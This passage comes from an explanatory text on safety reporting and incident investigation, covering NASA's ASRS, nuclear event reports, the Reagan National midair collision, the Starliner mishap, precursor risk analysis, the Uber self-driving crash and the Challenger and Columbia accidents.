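In its early days the system received about 400 reports a month. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million in all, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026) records 9,881 reports for that month, about half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. NASA issued 52 alerts that month, roughly one for every 190 reports. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, gives a processing cost of about $3 million a year and a forecast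 of some 126,000 aviation reports, which works out at about $24 per report.

### Choosing a design

Anyone setting up a reporting scheme has to decide who must report, what they must report and who will read it. American nuclear regulators settled most of these questions differently from the designers of the ASRS:

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Nuclear event reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Any individual | The company running the plant |
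| Obligation | Voluntary | Required by federal rules |
| Recipient | NASA, which cannot punish anyone | The NRC, which can |
| What they report | Anything that seems unsafe | Listed types of event, such as an unplanned start of a safety system |
| Deadline | None, but 10 days to qualify for the waiver | Hours for urgent events, 60 days for the full written report |
| Publication | Selected reports, without names | Nearly all reports, with the plant named |
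| Causes and remedies | Whatever the reporter offers | The company must describe both |

A legal duty to report works best when the event leaves evidence that the company can't easily hide. When a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, it stops supplying electricity, its instruments record what happened, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has inspectors based at the plant. A pilot who misreads a chart and lands safely may be the only person who knows about the mistake, in which case regulators can't enforce a duty to report it and have to rely on the pilot to report it voluntarily.

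Mandatory reports also make better statistics. If plants report nearly every event on the list, the NRC can use the reports to estimate the risk of an accident. The number of voluntary reports depends on who chooses to report, and NASA does not check whether the reports are accurate. But a fixed list can leave out unexpected events, so the National Academy of Engineering suggests that even a strict scheme may need a way to accept reports of serious events that do not fit its definitions. The two approaches can also work side by side. American airlines must notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents, while their pilots can voluntarily report other incidents to NASA.

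A legal duty to report only requires plants to tell the regulator about an incident. Someone still has to pass the lesson on to other plants, and nobody did that after the incident at Davis-Besse.

Publishing incident reports lets other companies learn from them and lets outsiders see whether the regulator responded, but it also gives reporters a reason to be vague about anything embarrassing. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) gets much of the benefit of both publication and confidentiality by publishing reports without names. The reports are confidential rather than anonymous, so an analyst can ask the reporter questions before NASA discards their identifying details. After that, nobody can contact the reporter, even if a later event makes the report look more important.

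Keeping reports anonymous is also harder in a young industry. Thousands of flights might match a report of an airliner drifting off its altitude, but if only three companies operate a new kind of machine, any useful account of its failure will probably identify the company.

Reports can go to a regulator or to a neutral organisation. People are more willing to admit mistakes to an organisation that can't punish them, and the FAA states that nobody has breached the confidentiality of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) under NASA's management. But NASA can only pass on warnings. A regulator can order a change the same day, but may never receive the report. NASA also runs a similar scheme for railways, where protection for people who report depends on agreements between the companies and the rail regulator. It expected about 4,000 railway reports in 2025.

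A reporting scheme can cover only incidents that caused harm, or it can include near misses too. Harm is comparatively easy to define, and limiting reports to it keeps their number manageable. But United's early descent hurt nobody, so a harm-only rule would have excluded the most useful warning of the TWA accident. Including near misses brings in many trivial reports, and the National Academy of Engineering warns that people may come to see an overloaded scheme as worthless. The ASRS accepts almost anything and pays experts to sort the reports, which it can afford because most need only a quick reading. If the rules required a full investigation of each one, the same volume would overwhelm the staff. Legislators writing reporting laws for AI also have to decide whether to include near misses.

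A written report of a near miss can later become evidence that a company knew about a danger and did nothing, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to discourage such reports. Keeping reports out of court would remove that reason, but it could also deprive injured people of evidence they need. A reasonable compromise is to protect the report but not the facts behind it, so that investigators can still use flight recordings, maintenance records and witnesses. The FAA's rule is similar, since the agency can pursue a violation it discovers independently of the report.

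### Just culture

In a just culture, an organisation does not punish people for honest mistakes that someone with their training and experience might make, but does punish gross negligence, deliberate violations and sabotage. European Union aviation law has contained a similar definition since 2014. A "no-blame" culture, by contrast, would protect everyone whatever they did.

Critics object that the protection can shield negligence. A careless pilot who nearly causes a collision can report it to NASA and keep flying, and the passengers may never find out. Other pilots may also take less care if they know a report will save them from a fine.

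Defenders usually reply that the protection has limits. The FAA's waiver does not cover deliberate violations or incompetence, and someone with a recent violation on record cannot use it. The FAA also gives up less than it seems to, because without the promise it would never have heard about many of these events. Punishment would not have prevented most of these events either. The threat of a fine can deter a pilot from knowingly breaking a rule, but the United crew did not know they were breaking one.

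This reply is convincing for honest errors, but excluding accidents is harder to defend as fair. The United and TWA crews made the same mistake, and the TWA crew may have been no more to blame. Yet under today's rules, only the United crew could have qualified for the waiver, even if the TWA crew had survived.

Excluding accidents makes more sense if the FAA's leniency is seen as part of an exchange. The FAA offers leniency to get information it would otherwise lack, and it would learn of an airliner crash without offering anything. The exchange still depends on who decides, after the event, whether a mistake was honest. If that person is a manager whose own decisions contributed to the event, staff have good reason not to report it.

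### How collection fails

People fail to report incidents for ordinary reasons as well as out of fear. They may be tired at the end of a shift, or may have fixed the problem so quickly that it did not seem worth spending half an hour writing it up. Some never realise that anything went wrong. Others have reported the same thing before and seen nothing change.

Several of these failures preceded the worst American air accident in more than two decades. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB blamed, among other things, the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway approach and its failure to review the available data or act on recommendations.

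There was plenty of data on near misses. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told the Senate in *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) that an aeroplane and a helicopter on one of two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times between January 2018 and February 2025. The gap was 500 feet or less in 348 of these cases. An earlier NTSB count, which used different data and covered a shorter period, found 15,214 close encounters. FlightGlobal quotes Homendy as saying that those data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time".

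According to the Washington Examiner, NTSB staff said the FAA mostly reviewed such events one at a time and asked whether anyone had broken a rule. Reviewing events this way could not reveal that a rule itself was dangerous. A helicopter flying at the route's recommended maximum height along the river's eastern bank would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner approaching one of the runways. Both crews could be following their instructions, so a reviewer looking for violations would find nothing to correct.

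The same staff said that FAA employees feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because reports made the facility look bad. For almost fifty years, American aviation had promised to protect people who reported, so a national policy evidently does not guarantee that a local manager will welcome bad news. Local controllers and helicopter operators had raised concerns anyway, and the FAA did not act on them. Ignoring reports probably leads to fewer of them later, since people have little reason to take even a small risk if nothing will change.

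Telling people what happened to their reports would help, but the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) cannot write back to them because it deletes their names. Its newsletter and public database are a partial substitute.

Under-reporting is easiest to detect by comparing reports with automatically recorded data. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that the Army took little part in reporting systems and did not monitor flight data from helicopters near major airports. Its safety staff therefore did not know that crews routinely flew above the permitted height, which either source could have revealed. Some weaknesses in these safety systems remain, according to a National Academies review of November 2026 described in UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026).

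### What a rising count means

AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA received an unusually large number of reports in 2023 and called the increase a sign of a healthy safety culture. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting scheme for charter and business operators, received fewer reports in 2025. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* describes the decline as an encouraging sign that safety measures were working, though the foundation promised to check for "reporting fatigue". Either interpretation could be right, but people who treat both a rise and a fall as good news are not using the count to measure safety.

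AIN (2025), an aviation news service, thought the foundation's numbers had more likely fallen because of lower participation, since NASA's had stayed high. The number of reports can also change for reasons unrelated to danger or honesty. NASA's ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Airlines now forward about 85 per cent of the reports ASRS receives, so the total could jump when another large airline connects its system to NASA's.

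Dividing the number of reports by the number of flights removes the effect of changes in traffic. The mix of minor and serious events can then help explain a rise in reports. If people have become more willing to report, reports of minor events should increase most, while reports of serious ones, which are harder to hide, should stay about level. If flying has become more dangerous, reports of serious events should increase as well.

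Analysts can also estimate how many events nobody reported, provided that two groups report independently. Suppose pilots report 60 close encounters in a year, controllers report 40, and 24 encounters appear in both sets:

1. Pilots reported 24 of the 40 encounters that controllers reported, or 60 per cent.
2. If pilots reported 60 per cent of all encounters, there were 60 / 0.6 = 100 in total.
3. The two groups together reported 60 + 40 − 24 = 76, so about 24 went unreported.

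The true number is probably higher, because both sides are more likely to report a frightening encounter than a mild one. The estimate is still more useful than a raw count. If the groups report 90 encounters the next year and the estimated total is still about 100, the danger is probably about the same and people are reporting a larger share of encounters.

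## Investigating an event and judging how close it came to disaster

A regulator may know that there were about 100 close encounters in a year without knowing how near any of them came to a collision, or what would prevent one. Someone has to investigate individual events to find out. This can be harder when everyone survives, because the people involved may disagree about whether anything serious happened. NASA and Boeing had that problem after the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule.

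### Starliner's crewed test flight

Starliner launched on 5 June 2024 with two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, for a mission of eight to 14 days. As it approached the space station, its software shut down five of the 28 small thrusters that steered it. The capsule could no longer move forward, and its control over pitch and yaw was weak. Wilmore had to fly it by hand. Troubleshooting restored four of the five, and Starliner docked.

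According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, NASA's investigators found that docking had been impossible until some of the thrusters recovered. They still endorsed the decision to keep trying, because backing away for another attempt or returning to Earth at once could have made the thruster problems worse. Helium, which pressurises the propulsion system, also leaked from seven of the eight helium manifolds.

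After a summer of tests, NASA brought the Starliner capsule back empty. It landed in New Mexico 93 days after launch, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March. During Starliner's descent, a thruster failed in the crew module, the part that returns to Earth, and only one other thruster could do the same job. If that one had failed too, any crew aboard would have died.

### From evidence to recommendations

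NASA says the purpose of an investigation is to find the cause of an event and recommend changes to prevent a repeat. Its investigators first secure the site and collect evidence, before repairs or routine data deletion can destroy it. They also need to interview witnesses early, because people who have discussed an event with each other tend to remember it the same way.

The thrusters that failed on Starliner's approach were in its service module, which separates before landing and burns up. Engineers therefore had to learn what they could while the capsule was docked, by firing its thrusters in orbit and running tests on the ground. One lesson SpaceQ (2026) lists from the investigation is that spacecraft should record thruster data more often to make faults easier to detect and explain.

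Investigators next build a timeline from instrument readings, recordings and witnesses' accounts, noting what each person could see at each moment. The timeline often has to begin long before the event. Starliner's thrusters had failed on both of its earlier, uncrewed flights, ten in December 2019 and three in May 2022. Even before the 2019 flight, tests had indicated that the thrusters could exceed the temperatures for which engineers had qualified them.

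A timeline helps investigators separate the fault that triggered an event from conditions that were already present. At Three Mile Island, the trigger was a failed pump, but the misleading light and the operators' training had been in place for months. Starliner's thrusters shut down during a few minutes of heavy use, but the heat problem and the pressure to launch were years old. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a scheduled launch date. If an organisation repairs only the trigger, the older conditions remain and can contribute to another event with a different trigger.

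Investigators then have to test each possible cause by checking what it implies against the evidence. For example, the investigators considered whether Wilmore's manual flying had overworked the thrusters, and concluded that it had not specifically contributed to the shutdowns. They thought the most likely causes were oxidiser partly turning to vapour, Teflon seals bulging inside the valves and restricting the flow, and the number of times the guidance system fired the thrusters. Ground tests later supported much of this. In September 2026, NASA attributed the problem to heat combined with features of the thrusters' design.

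NASA and Boeing did this step badly after the uncrewed flights. NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote in a letter to staff that those investigations often stopped at the direct cause or accepted a problem as an "unexplained anomaly" (reproduced in part by NASASpaceflight, 2026). In some cases they got even the direct cause wrong. De Havilland made a similar mistake when it modified the Comet without knowing why one had broken up near Elba.

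The last step is to recommend changes. A useful recommendation addresses a cause the investigators have established, names someone with the authority to act, and is specific enough for a later reviewer to check. The Starliner team made 61 recommendations. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* reports that engineers had resolved 22 of the flight's 28 suspected anomalies by June 2026.

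### Three models of cause

Investigators' findings depend partly on what they think a cause is. The simplest model is a chain of events, in which each fault leads to the next. Investigators using this model work backwards from the loss until they reach a point where somebody could have stopped the sequence.

The British psychologist James Reason developed a model based on layers of defence. These range from physical barriers and backup systems to procedures and training, and each has weaknesses. An accident happens when a hazard gets through every layer. Some weaknesses are mistakes by the people on the spot, but others come from decisions that designers and managers made years before.

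Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. A person or an automatic system has to keep a technology within safe limits. This requires knowing the limits, receiving accurate information and being able to act on it. When any of these is missing, the technology can gradually become dangerous even if every part works as designed.

An investigator using each model would look for different things in the Starliner case:

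| Model | What to look for | What it turns up |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of events | The fault that produced each later fault | Hot thrusters, restricted oxidiser flow, automatic shutdowns, loss of control |
| Layered defences | The safeguards that should have stopped the event, and the weakness in each | Tests that did not match flight conditions, unexplained failures on two earlier flights, a decision to accept the remaining risk |
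| Failed controls | Who had to enforce each limit, and what they knew | Boeing's poor oversight of its subcontractors, and a NASA contract that gave the agency little insight into the design |

A chain of events is the easiest account to test, but it has no natural starting point. An investigator who traces it back only to the valve seal will recommend a new seal, while one who traces it back to the decision to fly will recommend changes to how NASA accepts risk. The layered model leads investigators to look for causes beyond the actions of the last person to touch the controls. But every organisation has weaknesses, and after an accident it is easy to list them all without showing which ones contributed to it.

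Leveson's model is most useful when nothing has broken. On the helicopter route near Reagan National Airport, crews could nearly collide without breaking a rule. An investigator using the model there would ask who was supposed to keep the aircraft separated, instead of looking for a broken link. This takes more work, and it can spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels obliged to act. The models are compatible, though, and a thorough investigator would use the chain model to establish what happened and the other two models to ask why it was possible.

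The Starliner team interviewed 66 people, from engineers to senior managers, and identified three root causes, none of them a mechanical fault: NASA's hands-off contract, Boeing's inadequate systems engineering and subcontractor oversight, and a culture in NASA's Commercial Crew Program in which having two successful providers took priority over technical rigour.

The contract can't be the whole explanation, because SpaceX developed its capsule under the same NASA programme and was finishing its twelfth operational crew mission for the agency by late September 2026, according to *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028*. More plausibly, the hands-off approach left NASA dependent on each company's own engineering. That worked as long as the engineering was good, but NASA was poorly placed to notice when it was not.

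### Why NASA declared a mishap, and why so late

On 19 February 2026, NASA classified the Starliner flight as a "Type A mishap", its most serious category, which also includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia, although nobody had been hurt on Starliner. Qualifying events include a death, the loss of a crewed vehicle, an unexpected departure from controlled flight, and direct costs of at least $2 million. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports Isaacman's estimate that Starliner's problems cost about $200 million, or 100 times that threshold. NASA also cited the capsule's loss of manoeuvrability and the potential for a much worse outcome.

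The category is therefore a poor measure of how close the astronauts came to dying. It also covers a NASA research aircraft that landed with its wheels up without injuring either person aboard. The category matters in practice because it determines what kind of investigation follows and puts the event in the agency's mishap records, where engineers on later programmes can find it.

Payload reports that the investigators thought the flight might also count as a "high-visibility close call", a milder label, because the crew had regained control. That label would have fairly described the danger to the crew, but the financial loss alone was enough for Type A.

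NASA took more than 20 months to declare a mishap. Isaacman wrote that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the initial failure to declare one, and that the Commercial Crew Program had at first investigated itself. NASA chartered an independent team only in February 2025. The team finished its report that November, and NASA published it three months later, on the day it declared the mishap.

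The lack of a declaration also caused trouble while the astronauts were still in orbit. According to Gizmodo, Charlie Precourt, a former Shuttle commander on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said it contributed to an "excessive" period in which "risk ownership and the decision-making authority were unclear". Engineers argued about how to bring the crew home but didn't know which meeting would decide. Some also felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe.

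NASA knew on the day of docking that the capsule had lost control, and it could have declared a mishap provisionally and downgraded it later. Some delay was defensible, because in June 2024 nobody knew the final cost, and engineers who expect a formal inquiry may become guarded just when managers need them to speak freely. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports that the panel has since recommended that NASA require timely declarations, with "unambiguous" wording that would cover any event affecting the safety of a crew or spacecraft.

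### Separating investigators from regulators and courts

A programme that investigates itself has a reason to find that the problem was small. Regulators have a similar conflict of interest, because they approved the design and wrote the rules. The NTSB's investigators could blame the FAA for the helicopter route near Reagan National Airport partly because they did not work for the FAA. Congress had made the board fully independent of the FAA's parent department, the Department of Transportation, in 1975.

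In exchange for this independence, the board can only recommend changes, not order them. According to the NTSB's *2025 Annual Report to Congress*, the board adopted 1,436 investigative reports that year and issued 131 new safety recommendations, 14 of them urgent. Regulators may reject its advice, sometimes for good reasons, since they have to weigh the cost of a change against its benefits and the board does not.

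Courts, unlike investigators, decide whether someone broke the law or owes compensation, and a witness who might be sued or prosecuted has every reason to say as little as possible. A likely explanation is also often enough to justify a new valve or a clearer chart, but not to convict a pilot. Under international aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is therefore to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability.

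American law lets lawyers in a suit for damages use the board's factual records of an accident but not its conclusions. This protects investigators from pressure to write for one side, but injured people may have to pay their own experts to establish a cause that the government has already found. The rule is easier to defend when the factual records are detailed enough for those experts to work from.

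The Starliner investigation was only partly independent by this standard. The team was separate from the Commercial Crew Program, but NASA had chartered it. NASA also removed material from the published version for legal reasons and at Boeing's request, and many technical details about the thrusters and helium leaks are missing. Outside engineers can assess the criticism of management much better than the explanation of the hardware.

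### What was the chance that the rest would fail?

An investigation can establish the causes of a near miss without establishing how near it was. The NRC's precursor programme tries to put a number on this by asking what the chance was, given what failed, that the rest would have failed too. Its analysts work roughly as follows:

1. They start with a probabilistic risk assessment of the plant, including its event trees and fault trees.
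2. They mark as failed everything that actually failed.
3. They leave the remaining safeguards at their usual probabilities of failure, even those that worked on the day.
4. They add up the probabilities of all the remaining paths to core damage.

When a safeguard works, the event is still scored by the chance that it could have failed. In the invented reactor used earlier, a pump fails, a relief valve sticks open, and the operators have a 1 in 100 chance of failing to close the block valve in time. Even if they close it, the event scores 1 in 100. If a misleading light leaves them only an even chance of closing it in time, the same harmless outcome scores 1 in 2.

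Some precursors involve no event, such as a backup generator being broken for a month when nobody needed it. Analysts calculate how much such a fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

Adding the scores together gives a rough accident rate for a whole fleet. Suppose that over 1,000 reactor-years, analysts find twenty precursors that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage, and one that had a 6 in 1,000 chance:

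- 20 × 1/10,000 = 0.002
- 1 × 6/1,000 = 0.006
- 0.002 + 0.006 = 0.008 expected accidents in 1,000 reactor-years

This is about 8 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years, well within the NRC's benchmark of 100 per million for severe core damage.

Counting accidents would have been far less informative. If none occurred in those 1,000 reactor-years, an analyst could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate was below about 3,000 per million reactor-years. The National Academy of Engineering also thinks that many precursors are easier to analyse than accidents, because an accident can do so much damage that nobody can tell what happened.

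### Weaknesses of precursor analysis

In this example, a single event supplies three quarters of the total. Without it, the estimated rate would be 2 per million. One such event in 1,000 reactor-years is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true average of about 0.03 to 5.6 such events over the same period. The fleet's accident rate could therefore be anything from about 2 to 35 per million, even if the analysts had scored every event correctly and knew the frequency of the smaller ones exactly.

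The events' scores may be wrong because they come from models that tend to leave things out. An event on a path missing from the model might not count as a precursor at all.

Analysts can also underestimate how close an event came to disaster if they treat failures that share a cause as independent. Suppose that a thruster like the ones in Starliner's crew module normally fails on one descent in 1,000. After one had failed, an analyst who assumed independence would put the chance of losing its only backup at 1 in 1,000. But NASA has traced the actual failure to corrosion, which formed when leftover propellant reacted with carbon dioxide from the air, and the backup could have been corroding too. If the backup's chance of failure was really 1 in 10, the analyst's estimate was a hundred times too low. These probabilities are invented, but the real risk also depends on whether the backup was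 corroding.

Precursors can help correct this kind of mistake. The National Academy of Engineering points out that two linked failures will occur together more often than a model that treats them as independent would predict. Analysts who notice the excess can revise the model.

The sum can also count the same danger twice. If an accident requires both a stuck valve and a misreading by the operators, and each happens independently in 1 shutdown in 100, one accident is expected in 10,000 shutdowns. Those shutdowns will include about 100 stuck valves and 100 misreadings, each with a score of 1 in 100, so the scores add up to about two. Analysts who want an accident rate have to correct for this overlap, although it matters less if they only want to rank events by seriousness.

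Ranking events is probably the better use of the method. It gives a regulator a reason to investigate the one event at 6 in 1,000 before any of the twenty at 1 in 10,000. It also gives managers a reason to question the relief they feel after a near miss, which can lead them to mistake luck for proof of safety. A young technology has no tested model to supply the probabilities, so its investigators have to judge more crudely, by listing the safeguards that remained and asking how many the same cause could have defeated.

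### Hindsight

After an accident, people tend to believe that anyone watching should have seen it coming. The National Academy of Engineering thinks this bias helps explain why risk assessments made before and after an accident often differ so much. The bias also leads to bad recommendations. An investigator who thinks the danger was obvious will tell people to pay more attention, which doesn't help them pick out the next warning from the false alarms.

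Investigators can limit hindsight bias by recording what each person knew at the time and by looking for cases where the same signs led to nothing. Starliner's earlier thruster failures look like clear warnings now, but in 2024 managers also knew that the capsule had reached the station in 2022 despite them. The stronger criticism is that tests had revealed the heat problem before either flight, and NASA accepted the risk without resolving it. That information was available when managers decided, so the criticism would stand even if the crewed flight had gone perfectly.

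A good outcome can distort judgement too. The decision to keep trying to dock looks wise because it worked. The investigators had a better reason for endorsing it, since the alternatives could have put more strain on the thrusters. The decision to send the capsule home empty could have looked too cautious after it landed safely, if no one had investigated the thruster that failed on the way down.

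### Stopping at human error

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the car to take over if the software failed. The operator was looking down shortly before the crash, and records indicated that her phone was streaming a television programme. An investigator looking for someone to blame could have stopped at the operator's inattention.

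*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reanalysed the crash using official investigation files, company safety reviews and press reports. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", and each time it did, it could no longer use her earlier movement to predict her path. It also did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crossing might be trying to cross.

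The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and in that second the car travelled more than 50 feet. The operator got no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact. Even then the software did not brake hard, because Uber had assumed that the operator would intervene if a crash was imminent. The company had also disabled the car's original emergency braking system while the software was driving.

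Police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to get clear, which takes about half a second at a normal pace. Braking slightly earlier might have turned the accident into a near miss.

Uber relied on the operator's constant attention but had no routine way to check it. Five months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had no safety manager for its road tests and no formal safety plan. A more conscientious operator might have saved Herzberg's life, but people are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, and a replacement would have faced the same difficulty.

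Macrae sorts the sources of risk into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. Structural risks arise from how the parts of a system interact, and epistemic risks from what people know or fail to know about it. The groups overlap, and the one-second delay appears in more than one, so they are more useful for prompting an investigator's questions than for counting separate causes. Macrae calls the framework provisional because it comes from a single accident.

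### When the software learns

Much of what went wrong in Uber's car came from ordinary programming. An engineer could find the one-second delay in the code and remove it. The shifting classifications are harder to explain if the software learned to recognise objects from examples. Such a system stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "treat a person pushing a bicycle as a vehicle".

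Investigators can still experiment on the system by replaying the recorded scene, moving the bicycle or brightening the road, and seeing when the classification changes. This is similar to pumping water into a Comet airliner's cabin until it fails. The experiments may identify the conditions that produce the error without explaining why the system responds to them as it does.

The experiment works only if the developer has kept the exact version of the software, its settings and the data it received. Software, unlike aircraft wreckage, can be replaced overnight. Macrae found that new versions of Uber's software could go onto public roads without first passing a defined set of track tests. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe circuit about 50,000 times, but if the software changed along the way, the early trips provided little evidence about the version in use when the car killed Herzberg.

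Repairs are also less predictable. Replacing a valve seal usually affects only the valve, but retraining a system to recognise people with bicycles can change how it responds to motorcycles or prams. Developers have to repeat old tests as well as the one that exposed the fault. This problem is much larger for AI agents that can attempt almost any task on a computer. Cars running the same version share the same fault, so one investigation can lead to a correction for the whole fleet, but a bad correction will also reach every car.

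## Limiting exposure, stopping and resuming operations

An investigation can take months or years, and someone has to decide whether to keep operating in the meantime. That decision is easier when few people are at risk and few depend on the technology. Much of the work of limiting losses therefore comes before the first accident.

### Introducing a technology in stages

Suppose that a new airliner has a fault that destroys one flight in 50,000, and that engineers need eight months after the first crash to correct it. Each aircraft makes five flights a day:

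| | Fleet of 10 | Fleet of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to the first crash | 1,000 days | 25 days |
| Flights during the eight-month repair | 12,000 | 480,000 |
| Expected further crashes if flights continue | 0.24 | 9.6 |

Keeping the fleet small prevents most of the crashes after the first and gives engineers nearly three years to notice milder signs of the fault. It does not prevent the first crash, which comes after 50,000 flights on average in either fleet. Engineers also learn more slowly from a small fleet, and if the new airliner is safer than the ones it replaces, holding it back leaves passengers on the more dangerous aircraft.

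Operators can also test without people aboard. NASA flew Artemis I around the Moon in 2022 with no crew, and the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) lists problems the flight revealed. The Orion capsule's heat shield lost material in more than 100 places. Three of the four bolts that join the capsule to its service module melted more than expected, which in the worst case could let hot gas in behind the shield and break up the vehicle. Radiation caused circuit breakers in the power system to open 24 times without a command. Ground tests had given NASA no reason to expect the power failures, and engineers had used a faulty thermal model for the bolts.

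A third way to limit losses is to take reversible steps, such as giving a new system part of the work while keeping the old one ready. NASA's plans for returning to the Moon recently became more reversible.

### From a Moon landing to an Earth-orbit test

In February 2026 NASA changed Artemis III from the program's first crewed lunar landing to a test in low Earth orbit, planned for 2027, and moved the landing to Artemis IV in 2028. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that the model was Apollo 9, whose crew tested the lunar lander in Earth orbit four months before Apollo 11 landed. NASA's safety panel had complained that the old plan packed too many objectives into one mission, according to Starlust's *NASA’s 2025 Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel report reveals critical 'risks'*. NASA also made the change because neither of the two companies building landers was going to have one ready on the original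 schedule.

Under NASA's (2026) plan, four astronauts will dock their Orion capsule with a test version of Blue Origin's Blue Moon lander and spend about two days trying out its cabin, controls and life support. They will then dock with a SpaceX Starship for up to two hours, without going inside. As Rock-Torcivia (2026) points out in *What's next for NASA?*, the crew will be hours from Earth instead of days if something fails. They can close the hatch, undock and go home, which a crew stranded on the Moon could not do.

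*Artemis Rewritten* (Chandra, 2026) notes that the extra mission has dangers of its own. NASA will have to coordinate three spacecraft launched on three different rockets, which it has never done. In Earth orbit, NASA also cannot test landing on rough ground or the effects of lunar dust, which clogged filters and stuck to seals during Apollo.

The companies must also land on the Moon without a crew before astronauts try it. The inspector general's March 2026 audit criticised these demonstrations because the landers would differ too much from the ones that carry people. SpacePolicyOnline reports that they need not include life support, airlocks or, in Starship's case, the elevator. The lighter vehicles will need less propellant, so the companies will not fully test the refuelling in space that a crewed landing requires. Combining the audit with the later plan for Artemis III gives this picture:

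| | Artemis III, in Earth orbit | Required uncrewed test at the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Docking with Orion | Both landers | Neither |
| Life support | Blue Moon | Neither |
| Landing | Neither | Both |
| Take-off from the Moon | Neither | Both, but only Blue Moon has to reach orbit |
| Starship's elevator | No | No |

Unless someone adds a test, the first crew to land in Starship will depend on an elevator and a life support system that have never worked in space. NASA officials told the auditors that they had left life support out of the uncrewed demonstration after weighing risk, cost and schedule. A partial test can still be worth flying, as Artemis I was. It also lacked parts of Orion's life support, but it revealed the heat shield problem. However, a successful demonstration would be evidence only for the parts that flew, and managers under pressure may be tempted to treat it as evidence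 for the whole lander.

### Challenger and Columbia

Finding a fault in an early test helps only if people treat it as a fault. The Space Shuttle's boosters were built in segments, and each joint had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas in. The design assumed that the gas would never damage the rings, but it did on the second flight, in November 1981.

Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, responded to this with tests. They found that a ring with deeper damage could still seal, and concluded that they had a margin of safety. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, later objected that a ring designed not to erode at all has no margin once it starts eroding. More damage followed in January 1985, when gas got past a first ring during a launch at 53°F, and that April, when gas burned through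 a first ring and damaged the backup.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger below 53°F. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Challenger took off the next morning at 36°F and broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

The engineers had struggled to prove their case partly because they looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, and some of those flights had launched in warm weather. The commission also counted the flights without damage. It found that rings had suffered heat damage on 3 of the 20 flights launched at 66°F or above, and on all four launched at lower temperatures.

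In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a recurring fault as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster. Vaughan argued that managers mostly followed the rules, contrary to the popular account that they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. Each time the rings came back damaged, engineers analysed the damage and classed it as an acceptable risk. The next decision started from that judgement, and no single step looked reckless. Vaughan's account explains the years before the accident better than it explains the evening before the launch, when engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that launching was unsafe.

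NASA repeated the pattern with the foam on the Shuttle's fuel tank. The specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the vehicle, but the Columbia accident board found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Managers came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002 a large piece of foam struck one of the boosters, and NASA kept flying while engineers studied the problem. On Columbia's launch in January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the hole the foam had made, and seven more astronauts died.

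### Why a near miss can feel like a success

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether near misses make people bolder. In one experiment, participants controlled a Mars rover with a dust storm in the forecast. They could stop and wait, or drive on and face a 40 per cent chance of a mission-ending wheel failure if they met a severe storm. Some also learned that the rover had already driven through storms undamaged.

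Of those who knew about the earlier escapes, 75 per cent chose to drive on, compared with 13 per cent of the others. Those who knew also judged the situation less risky, although both groups had the same figure for the chance of wheel failure. Dillon and Tinsley argue that knowing about the escapes made the same probability feel less dangerous.

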